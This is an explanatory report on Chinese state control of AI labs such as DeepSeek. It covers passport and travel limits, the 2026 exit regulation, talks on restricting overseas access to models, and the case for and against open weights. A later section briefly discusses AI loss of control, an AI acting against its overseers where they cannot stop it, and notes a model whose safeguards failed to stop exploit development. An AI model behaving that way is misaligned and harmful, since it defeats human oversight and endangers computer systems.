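# Will the Chinese state curb the openness and staff mobility of AI labs like DeepSeek?

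## What has been reported about travel limits on Chinese AI staff

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou, Zhejiang province, in May 2023, and its parent company is the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, its V3 and R1 models drew worldwide attention for their capabilities and low cost. V3 reportedly took less than $6 million to develop, and R1, released in January 2025, works through a problem in writing before it answers. The American technology site The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had all embraced DeepSeek's technology by early March. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) reports that Liang was invited in January 2025 to comment on Premier Li Qiang's draft of the government's annual work report.

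DeepSeek gives away much of its work, and observers have argued since 2025 over whether the Chinese state will let it and its rivals continue. Some terms in this debate need defining. Open weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model, published so that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify it. Chinese officials and companies often call this "open source", which strictly means code and other components under a free licence. Open publication means releasing papers and technical reports that describe how a company built a model, whether or not it releases the weights. With API access, people use a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's computers. Political scientists call it securitization when a government starts to treat something it once left to business or science as a matter of national security, and claims control over it for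 that reason.

Staff mobility is separate from all of these. A government can stop engineers from travelling while lettheir company release new model weights, or do the reverse. The reasons for control also differ, because the people who built a model know about the failed experiments behind it and the plans for its successor, which a download doesn't include. A limit on travel therefore doesn't prove that a limit on releases will follow, or show what will come of the July 2026 talks on overseas access to Chinese models.

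### The passports at DeepSeek

The Information published the first account of travel limits at DeepSeek on 14 March 2025, in a story by Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu. Three anonymous people familiar with the company told the reporters that executives had in recent weeks barred some of the employees who research and develop its models from travelling abroad freely. Two other anonymous sources said the Zhejiang government had begun to screen potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

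According to NDTV's summary of the story, the parent company, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. The purpose was to prevent leaks of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets", according to the story as quoted in a short note by the technology site The Verge (mirrored as The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*).

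NDTV's retelling changed some of these details. It said that the government had tightened its rules on the company and now had a direct role in deciding who could invest, and that Xi Jinping's administration had labelled DeepSeek a "national treasure". Osawa and Liu had attributed the travel limits to executives, and "a status akin to national treasure" was their own description of the startup. NDTV also credited the three anonymous sources to the reporter at The Verge, who was relaying someone else's story.

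Nobody has established who initiated the order. Executives issued it, but they may have acted on their own or at an official's request. The stated reason fits both possibilities, since companies protect trade secrets and the government protects state secrets. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* listed the origin of the restrictions as unconfirmed and the number of people affected as unclear. DeepSeek then employed about 130 people and High-Flyer about 200, so even a rule for everyone at both firms would have covered only about 330.

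The screening of investors is better evidence of government involvement, because the sources for it named the provincial authorities. At the time, DeepSeek had never taken outside money, partly to avoid pressure to commercialise its products too quickly, but The Information had reported in February that it was considering its first fundraising. DeepSeek later accepted outside investors, and by July 2026 they included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state fund for the AI industry, according to Fortune (2026).

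### From advice to approval

Two weeks before the passport story, the Wall Street Journal reported, also citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to a Reuters summary of the report, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that travellers would divulge confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States might have executives detained and use them as bargaining chips, as they believed had happened to a Huawei executive whom Canada held at Washington's request during the first Trump administration.

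GZERO Media (2025) stressed that there was no official travel ban, only warnings from officials in technology centres such as Beijing and Shanghai. The Decoder reported that executives in AI and other strategic industries were advised to visit the United States and its allies only when absolutely necessary. The fear of detention explains much of this advice, and it has nothing to do with openness, because it would apply equally to the head of a company that published nothing.

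More than a year later, on 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to restrict travel by people in advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, if the agencies considered them strategically important. These people now needed approval from the relevant authorities before any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which again cited people familiar with the matter. This requirement is stricter than the earlier duty to report trips, and it covers every destination, whereas the 2025 advice concerned the United States and its allies.

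Bloomberg's sources attributed the restrictions to government agencies, whereas the passport story had left open who was responsible. It is still unclear who gave the order at DeepSeek in 2025, but on this account the state was deciding about individual trips by employees of private companies by 2026. The kind of employer was new, since China had long controlled the travel of senior managers at state-owned enterprises, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

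Several later summaries have confused the dates. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published on the day of the Bloomberg report, said the controls at DeepSeek began "earlier this year", which would be 2026. But it also said they began shortly after R1, which was released in January 2025. The error makes fourteen months of gradual tightening look as if it happened in two. The same article said researchers across the industry were surrendering their passports to their employers, whereas Bloomberg reported that they needed approval to travel.

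### The exit rules of September 2026

The evidence so far comes from anonymous sources, but China has also published a regulation on leaving and entering the country. Li Qiang signed it on 31 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), and it took effect on 15 September. Most of its 19 articles deal with ordinary matters such as safety warnings, visa applications and agencies that handle paperwork for travellers.

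The clause that matters for AI companies is in Article 4 of the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). It allows the commerce ministry and other central government departments to impose exit bans, which stop named individuals at the border. The bans can apply to Chinese citizens who violate the rules on export control or on the import and export of technology in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The clause has no time limit, while bans on the article's other two grounds, passport or border offences and crimes abroad against national security, last between six months and three years. Under Article 6, the authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, but they need not notify the person at all if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

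Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the power narrowly. They argue that it requires both a violation and a possible danger, and that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer. They add that the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by a Japanese body that advises exporters on trade controls, reads the power more broadly, saying the regulation gives a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of a particular export law. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

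The wording of the technology clause supports Song and Guan's reading, because it treats the violation and the danger as a single condition. In practice the two readings may differ little. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether a conversation, remote access to a system or a laptop carried abroad could amount to a transfer of controlled technology. They include AI researchers among those who should check before travelling, and tell companies to take particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a competitor abroad. If a conversation can count as an export, officials could easily find a violation, depending largely on which technologies the state controls. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 would add 23 AI technologies. Nobody outside the government knows how officials will use the clause. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that examined the rules for businesses,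 had found no implementing rules or reported cases by 6 November.

The published law does not fully explain the reported approvals. Bloomberg described people who must ask permission to travel because of the work they do, and did not suggest that they had broken any rule. Song and Guan read the regulation as giving no ground for this. The approvals would have to rest on some other authority, perhaps unpublished instructions, and a researcher who is refused may then have no written decision to appeal. Writing about public officials, Song and Guan distinguish an employer keeping someone's travel documents, which is an internal procedure, from a restriction enforced by border police, which requires a formal decision by a competent authority. What DeepSeek's staff reportedly experienced in 2025 looks like an internal procedure. This makes little practical difference to an engineer without a passport,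 but it affects how far the state itself can be said to have gone.

### Families, and the Manus case

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported, again citing anonymous sources, that the approval requirement now extended to some relatives. Article 4 does not mention relatives. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, officials had recently explained the wider limits to those affected, including well-known startup founders and the heads of strategically important companies. The spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives needed permission even for short trips. Bloomberg added that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every family. Beijing reportedly planned to expand the list over time.

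A limit on families makes more sense as a guard against emigration than against leaks. Executives' children are unlikely to know about model designs, but an executive whose family must stay in China has a strong reason to come back. This is an inference from the measure itself, but it agrees with the official motive Bloomberg reported. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, officials grew more worried about an outflow of technology and talent after the American company Meta bought Manus for $2 billion.

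Manus is a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Beijing eventually made Meta undo its purchase of Manus. CISTEC notes press reports that in March 2026, while the deal was in dispute, the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. If those reports are right, the state could already stop a particular person from leaving months before the new regulation. Song and Guan trace the legal basis for exit restrictions to an article of the older exit and entry law.

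The Manus case came a year after the passport restrictions at DeepSeek, so it cannot explain them, but it helps explain why the controls of 2026 went further and came alongside controls on investment. The Next Web reported that in late April China's planning agency and other bodies told AI firms including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital unless they had clearance. New rules on outbound investment followed on 1 July, which Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe as the first systematic regulation of its kind for mainland investors. This is a fairly plain form of securitization, but the perceived threat was the loss of whole companies and their teams to foreign owners, and free model weights played no part in the Manus affair.

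### Conferences, recruitment and emigration

There is little evidence of how the limits have affected researchers' movement. The Reuters story on the Wall Street Journal's report, which the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reposted, includes two anecdotes about conferences from early 2025. Liang declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris, and the founder of another Chinese AI company cancelled a trip to the United States. Founders turn down conferences for many reasons, and two cases are weak evidence about the engineers and researchers below them. The Next Web argues that the passport requirement complicates international collaboration, which is plausible, but it gives no examples.

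The migration figures are of limited use. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of an October 2026 New York Times article, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China "made the opposite journey". This could mean that 30 people moved to the United States for each one who moved the other way, or that 30 were working there, whenever they had arrived, for each one who moved to China that year, which is a very different ratio. Either way, the figure is for 2025, before the approvals and the exit rules, so it cannot measure their effect.

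The Next Web cites another figure, an 89% fall in the migration of AI talent to the United States since 2017. The figure is not limited to people from China, and most of the period came before the first reports that High-Flyer was holding passports. The Trump administration has also made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, so US rules could explain a fall in arrivals as easily as Chinese ones. Meanwhile, China is recruiting foreign scientists with a new visa and generous grants while holding on to its own researchers.

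Bloomberg's September report raised a possibility that none of these numbers would measure. Chinese researchers with international ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave, because the limits fall on those who have already become important. The limits could then keep the field's current leaders in China but push some of their successors to leave while they still can.

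## The case that state control will end openness

Forecasts that China will stop giving its AI models away predate the reports of travel limits. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) described Beijing's approach to AI as hands-off so far and suggested that this could soon change. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, published soon after R1 came out, praised the company's openness but doubted that it would last. It argued that since China does not let civilians buy guns, Beijing would be unlikely to let an open model spread once one person could use it to cut off a city's electricity. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models, but saw no guarantee that this support would continue.

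The forecasts became more confident in July 2026, after news of government talks with AI companies about overseas access. Forbes published an article titled *The Chinese AI Blockade Is Coming*. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that China and the United States increasingly regarded the best models as strategic assets to control, not to export freely. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed Moonshot AI to release a model as capable as Kimi K3 with open weights.

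Past Chinese policy gives these forecasts some support. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) traces a cycle that began with light regulation in 2017. A crackdown on technology companies followed from 2020 to late 2022, and then the government loosened restrictions to help the economy. The present tolerance could be one more phase of this cycle. But the Party was reasserting its authority over companies during the crackdown, so that crackdown is an imperfect guide to what officials would do about model weights.

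The argument that security concerns will end openness starts from the premise that advanced AI becomes a strategic asset. The state therefore guards the people who know how to build it, which would explain the travel limits. If published weights and papers give foreigners the same knowledge, the state will guard those too. There is good evidence that Beijing treats AI as strategic and has begun to control the movement of researchers, but the claim that a published model reveals what its engineers know is doubtful.

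### What a released model gives away

DeepSeek published its code, its model and a technical report, but not its training data, as ChinaTalk noted. This is usual for open-weight models, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*. Users can't tell from the weights which data the company used, so that knowledge stays with its engineers, along with knowledge of failed experiments and plans for later models.

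Technical reports reveal more of a lab's methods than weights do. ChinaTalk wrote that DeepSeek's openness let any curious developer learn from its cost-saving innovations and build on them. But a company can leave whatever it considers most valuable out of a report. The claim that openness gives away know-how is therefore partly right about papers and weak about weights. A government that mainly wanted to protect know-how could keep engineers in the country and have companies publish less detail, while still letting them release weights for free.

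Publishing a model's weights gives away the finished model, which an engineer can't take abroad. An engineer would need chips, data and time to rebuild it, whereas anyone with the right hardware can run the weights as soon as they download them. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards. According to Cheung and Wang, the Chinese scholar Gu Lingyun said at a court roundtable in May 2026 that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. The better reasons for restricting weights therefore concern what a model can do, and the travel limits are poor evidence about those reasons.

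### The July 2026 talks

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had met leading technology companies over the previous month to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. The story, reprinted by the Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the state planning agency attended. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

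Two of the sources said participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models. One of them said officials considered using the national security law to punish anyone who leaked or stole a company's AI technology and raised the possibility of new restrictions on who can fund AI startups.

Reuters reported that officials were still discussing the scope of the restrictions, which might apply only to future models, and that it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. The ministry, the planning agency and the three companies did not respond to questions.

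The limits on overseas access could stop open releases, because a company that puts its weights on a public website can't keep foreigners from downloading them. A provider can at least try to block foreign users from an online service, but for an open-weight model, a ban on overseas access amounts to a ban on publication. The penalties for leaks would not by themselves stop open releases, because a company that publishes its own weights is not leaking them.

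Reuters could not learn how the restrictions would work, and looked for hints in the May roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers there. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork with a regulator. Frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls. The most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed, or developers could open it only within strict limits. The proposal was not yet law by late July, but a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining its reasoning to the general public, which suggests that the idea had spread beyond legal scholars.

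Some accounts of the talks have confused the scholars' ideas with the ministry's. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute, listed licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones among the controls proposed at the talks. It also reported, citing Reuters, that the ministry had focused on tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, meaning training other models on their outputs. The reprinted Reuters story describes officials discussing leaks and theft but doesn't mention distillation. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) included a ban on public release among the options at the ministry's meetings, but Reuters had attributed that option to the roundtable.

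Some further evidence suggests that officials were consulting the industry. According to a Hoover Institution list of articles, the Financial Times reported on 21 July that Beijing was asking companies how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and best startups. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies*, a machine-written summary of press reports, adds that the possible controls covered key training data. If so, officials were also thinking about know-how that open-weight releases already leave out.

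However, leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Executives have reason not to tell foreign visitors about private meetings with a ministry. But they may have been telling the truth, since a ministry could discuss future models with labs without pressing them to close current ones. The Asia Society itself thought the consensus for open weights might be less durable than the labs believed.

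### What might change Beijing's mind

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, asks in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) which dangers would make officials intervene. He notes that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. It did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk. Webster expects officials to intervene only when security risks that they can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of openness. The inference from past releases is reasonable, but it assumes that officials had weighed each one, and officials who were still undecided would also have allowed them.

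China is behind the United States in AI, so protecting a technical lead is a weak motive for restricting its labs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. Webster puts the gap between the leading open Chinese models and the leading American ones at roughly six months, which he calls the Silicon Valley consensus. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights therefore changes little. Most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China. The United States has enough, but it already has stronger models.

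That reasoning would no longer hold if Chinese models overtook American ones, and The Strategist suggests that China would then be less willing to share them. In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat every rival on a leaderboard for frontend coding (programming the visible parts of websites), and Moonshot still published the full weights on 27 July. But a lead in one kind of programming is much less valuable than a lead in AI as a whole, so this doesn't show what Beijing would do if Chinese models led overall.

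Cyber misuse is a more plausible trigger, and Webster considers it entirely possible that it will lead the state to restrict openness. People are worried because Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found long-standing vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic gave it only to organisations it trusted. If a Chinese company published the weights of a similar model, criminals and hostile governments could use it against Chinese systems. Webster adds that a disaster traced to a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, and compares this to the recriminations over Covid.

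Chinese officials worry about Mythos, but that isn't a clear reason to close China's own models. Reuters' sources said the authorities feared that Washington might use Mythos against China, and keeping Chinese weights secret would do nothing to prevent that. Secrecy might even hinder defenders, since Chinese developers have promoted open weights partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and adapt them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) explains the July talks more simply, saying that Beijing had seen Washington control the release of dangerous models and wanted to be able to do the same.

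It is also unclear how close Chinese models are to the danger. FDD says Z.ai has publicly deployed products with capabilities similar to those of Mythos. Webster cites a joint American and British government analysis that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models significantly behind those of the best American ones. The same analysis found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Webster concludes that Chinese models already pose a real risk of misuse, though evidently not enough to stop their release.

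Webster gives two reasons why even a Chinese equivalent of Mythos might not lead to a ban. First, China was already very vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by the United States, so a new tool changes the form of the threat more than its size. Second, a model is dangerous only when combined with skilled people and computing power, both of which Anthropic's discoveries required. A published model would matter most to an attacker who had the skill, resources and motive to harm China and lacked only a better model. Webster doubts anyone can say whether such attackers exist.

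Biological and chemical weapons raise a similar problem. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar with funding from a major state research programme, has proposed barring the release of any model whose weights could help someone make components of such weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Webster notes that officials could choose milder measures, such as keeping dangerous information out of the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. Refusals offer less protection in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can modify it. Officials would also need good tests to tell safe models from dangerous ones. The Wire China warns that a dangerous model that passed a badly designed test would spread around the world.

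Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Official concern about this grew during 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Beijing's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a mid-November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. The essay warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI aims contrary to what people expect of it, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, who researches Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

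The essay shows that the Party permits alarm about AI in one of its most important journals, but it is weaker evidence of a plan to close models. jacquesthibs points out that some may read it as the journal's own opinion and that it doesn't call for slowing down. The danger it describes doesn't depend on publishing a model's weights, since a company could lose control of a model whose weights it had kept secret. Publishing them would make things worse mainly because no one could recall the copies.

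Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced models turn out to be dangerous, the Americans, who are ahead, will probably find out first. Chinese officials may therefore think they can wait, see what goes wrong in the United States and block the next Chinese release if necessary. They might also learn which safeguards work and let the releases continue. This would explain why the government can publish serious warnings without acting on them, but waiting works only if China stays behind and the first accident happens elsewhere.

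Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to trigger restrictions on open models, though outsiders might expect it to in a one-party state. Chinese internet users must verify their identities, and the authorities monitor the platforms that reach large audiences. Developers build some political discipline into the weights before release, and strict rules cover AI services hosted in China. A dissident could in theory run an open model privately, but the most capable ones can require hardware that costs millions of dollars, and the dissident would still need the monitored platforms to reach a mass audience. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but a ban on new releases would not remove the ones people have already downloaded.

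### American claims about DeepSeek

American politicians have argued since early 2025 that DeepSeek serves the Chinese state. If it does, Beijing could end its openness. On 3 March 2025 Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, members of the House intelligence committee, wrote to state governors that DeepSeek's users were unknowingly giving the Chinese Communist Party sensitive information such as contracts and financial records. Freifeld (2025), in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, reported the letter and bans in the Commerce Department and in states including Virginia, Texas and New York.

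The lawmakers' claim is about the data that people type into DeepSeek's app. It doesn't apply to people who download the weights and run the model on their own computers, and it doesn't show who decides what DeepSeek publishes. ChinaTalk argued around the same time that the company was not a government front, because it behaved so differently from traditional state-backed industry and had no government contracts. DeepSeek's ties to the state have grown closer since then, because a state fund is now an investor.

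Even very close ties between DeepSeek and the state would add little to the case that the state will end the lab's openness. As Webster notes, the government can already stop any Chinese company from releasing weights, whoever owns it. Influence over DeepSeek would make such an order easier to carry out, but officials could equally use that influence to keep the releases going.

American labs have also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. If Chinese models owe much of their ability to American ones, Beijing has fewer secrets to protect, and the case for secrecy is weaker. The accusation also suggests that closure would offer limited protection, since American companies keep the weights of their leading models private and say they were copied anyway.

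American restrictions could make openness less valuable to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has floated sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering import restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. If the administration went ahead, Chinese labs would lose some of the foreign users their free models have attracted, and Beijing would have less to lose by ending the open release of those models.

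### Closing for money

Chinese companies may also close their models without an order from the state. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, reported that Alibaba had launched two new models only as online services and that Z.ai was keeping one of its own closed. ChinaTalk argued that the labs needed revenue. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $100 million into the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government had praised open source in policy documents but had not paid for it, and ChinaTalk said it would be very surprised if the government spent the billions required.

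Employees within companies disagree about whether to release models openly. Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist's contributor in May 2026 that their research team favoured open models because of what it could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue from closed ones. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons too. A closed model is therefore not in itself evidence of state control. Stronger evidence would be a company cancelling a planned release on official orders.

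## The case that Beijing will preserve openness

Analysts who expect China to keep its AI models open argue that openness serves the state as well as the companies. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance at the research programme MATS, makes this argument in Asia Society's account of the July 2026 conference in Shanghai and describes openness as a long-term direction of Chinese policy. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to issue narrow prohibitions and avoid deterring good-faith innovation. Models as strong as Kimi K3 have appeared since then. If that balance between prohibition and innovation holds, Loke sees little incentive for a blanket ban.

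Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reaches a similar conclusion in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference. Cheap, open American alternatives are scarce, so Beijing has a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Schaefer thinks it isn't ready to give that up. Cheung and Wang call the support for open weights a calculated strategy, which security concerns have not yet changed.

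None of them expects Beijing to leave model releases unregulated. Schaefer predicts more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Loke expects officials to keep exploring risk tiers and disclosure, and Cheung and Wang expect tiers that could confine the most sensitive models to China. Their forecasts could therefore still be right if a rule closed a handful of the most capable models, which are the ones the pessimists worry about.

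Loke also uses "openness" broadly, to include sharing know-how and infrastructure, and considers it "almost beside the point" whether future Chinese AI comes as open weights. China could therefore stop publishing weights and still count as open. This makes the forecast more likely to be right, but less useful for predicting whether people will be able to download DeepSeek's next model.

### What official policy promises

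Official support for open source is older than DeepSeek. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, where it meant open-source development in general and the sharing of advances across industries. It could not have referred to today's language models, because the Google paper that made them possible had been published only a few days before the plan. The plan committed the state to openness in general but didn't settle what companies may do with model weights.

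In 2023 Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for aid to developing countries. It had a single line encouraging open-source AI, according to Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026). The initiative was a diplomatic proposal and created no duty that anyone could enforce against Beijing. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI does bind companies, and Webster points out that it commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

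The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 can direct ministries and local governments. Cheung and Wang quote its call to help countries of the Global South strengthen their AI capabilities. Officials could do that through training courses or online services, without publishing any models. In his July 2026 speech, Xi presented the 15th Five-Year Plan, which began that year, only as a source of opportunities for other countries, and made no promise about open models in connection with it.

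A lab could not use any of these plans in court to defend a release that officials wanted to stop, but the plans still have some influence inside the government. Sheehan notes that people across the Chinese system quote Xi in regulatory disputes and grant applications, so an official who wants models to stay open has lines to cite.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi spoke in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, ten days after Reuters reported the talks on restricting overseas access. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to the official English text (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). The text mentions open source only in that sentence and contains no vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models, although Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported one. Xi's specific pledges were 5,000 training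 places for people from developing countries, cooperation centres with six international groupings and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

Webster argues that Xi did not commit China to open weights whatever the risk. Xi's next point was that AI must be "secure and controllable", and near the end he called for better measures against loss of control. Webster connects this pairing of openness and control to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. On this reading, the government supports open models and insists on control, but has not decided how to balance the two.

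Sheehan also found the endorsement weak. Open models are China's best selling point abroad, and much of the speech was a pitch to foreign governments, so Sheehan would have expected a stronger endorsement from a fully committed leadership. Xi quoted an old saying about adapting to circumstances, which Sheehan tentatively took to mean that the current approach could change.

Loke, by contrast, reads the speech as the culmination of years of movement towards openness. Webster's reading fits the text better, since Xi asked for both things and gave no rule for choosing between them. Still, Xi kept the line on open source while his officials were discussing restrictions, which is some evidence that Beijing will preserve openness. He also urged countries not to overstretch the idea of national security in AI. He was criticizing the United States, but others could make the same criticism of China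 if it restricted its models too broadly.

### What the state gains from open models

The most obvious gain is worldwide use. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, publishes usage data. By 11 October 2026, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly usage there for 24 consecutive weeks, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). The data leave out people who use a company's own app or run a model on their own machines, and they don't separate open Chinese models from closed ones.

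Older figures from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, cover open weights directly. Meinhardt and colleagues report that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of its downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for models from American developers. The lead was much larger among modified models, which matter more than downloads because a downloaded model may never be used. In September 2025, 63% of new modified models were based on Chinese originals.

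Some Chinese scholars expect China to gain influence as other countries adopt its models. Cheung and Wang cite Zhang Huibin, a law professor who argues that these countries will naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with the models. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng urges China to use open source and low prices to win commercial and geopolitical influence in third countries. But a downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker does, so its users depend less on the maker than customers of an online service do. China would keep its influence mainly by releasing new models that those users want.

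Beijing would have more control over a model offered only as an online service, but many foreign customers won't use Chinese services. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

Openness also earns China goodwill. Webster observes that American companies keep even their older models closed, while China appears to share its best with everyone. Cheung and Wang compare the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, to the development bank China set up a decade earlier, with access to models taking the place of finance. Beijing could probably keep much of this goodwill by releasing models somewhat weaker than its best, so goodwill is a stronger reason to preserve some openness than to keep frontier models open.

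The commercial benefits are less certain. Webster suggests that people who use Alibaba's Qwen models might also buy its cloud services. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the Asia Society account, found that AI labs earn little from text models within China and that foreign demand drives their growth. But anyone can host an open model and keep the income from it. The investor Cynthia Zhang told Yicai that Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open models for large businesses, had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have started seeking a share of outside hosts' earnings.

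Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies to cut prices. Webster thinks this may appeal to Chinese leaders who want to retaliate for American chip controls. Zhang said a leading American model is highly profitable for only about six months before its price starts to fall, though competition between American companies could also cause that fall. Zhang did not expect Chinese developers to match the revenues of OpenAI or Anthropic soon.

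Within China, free models help AI spread through the economy, which Loke considers one of the policy's main purposes. Cheung and Wang add that government offices, banks and the military can run open weights offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. But such use doesn't require a public release, because a developer could supply the weights privately to approved Chinese users. The gains abroad are therefore a better reason to expect public releases than the state's own use of the models.

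### Why scarce chips favour open weights

A lab needs chips both to train new models and to serve users, so a popular service leaves fewer chips for research. When a lab publishes a model's weights, other companies can serve users on their own chips, including companies abroad that can buy the Nvidia hardware American export controls keep out of China. Webster gives this as one reason open release suits Chinese startups.

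The shortage is severe. Cheung and Wang cite figures that put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for the four biggest American technology firms, and at under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts combined. Liang Wenfeng told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a model without waiting for its developer.

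Alibaba's behaviour fits this explanation. As a large cloud provider, it can serve more users itself, and it has held back some of its strongest models, though it returned to open weights for the top model in its Qwen 3.8 series. If the shortage eased, startups might also hold back their strongest models. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, up from about 1.2 billion in all of 2025, according to a report by The Information repeated on the Chinese business site Huxiu in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026). But Liang told investors that computing power was still the company's biggest constraint.

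### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

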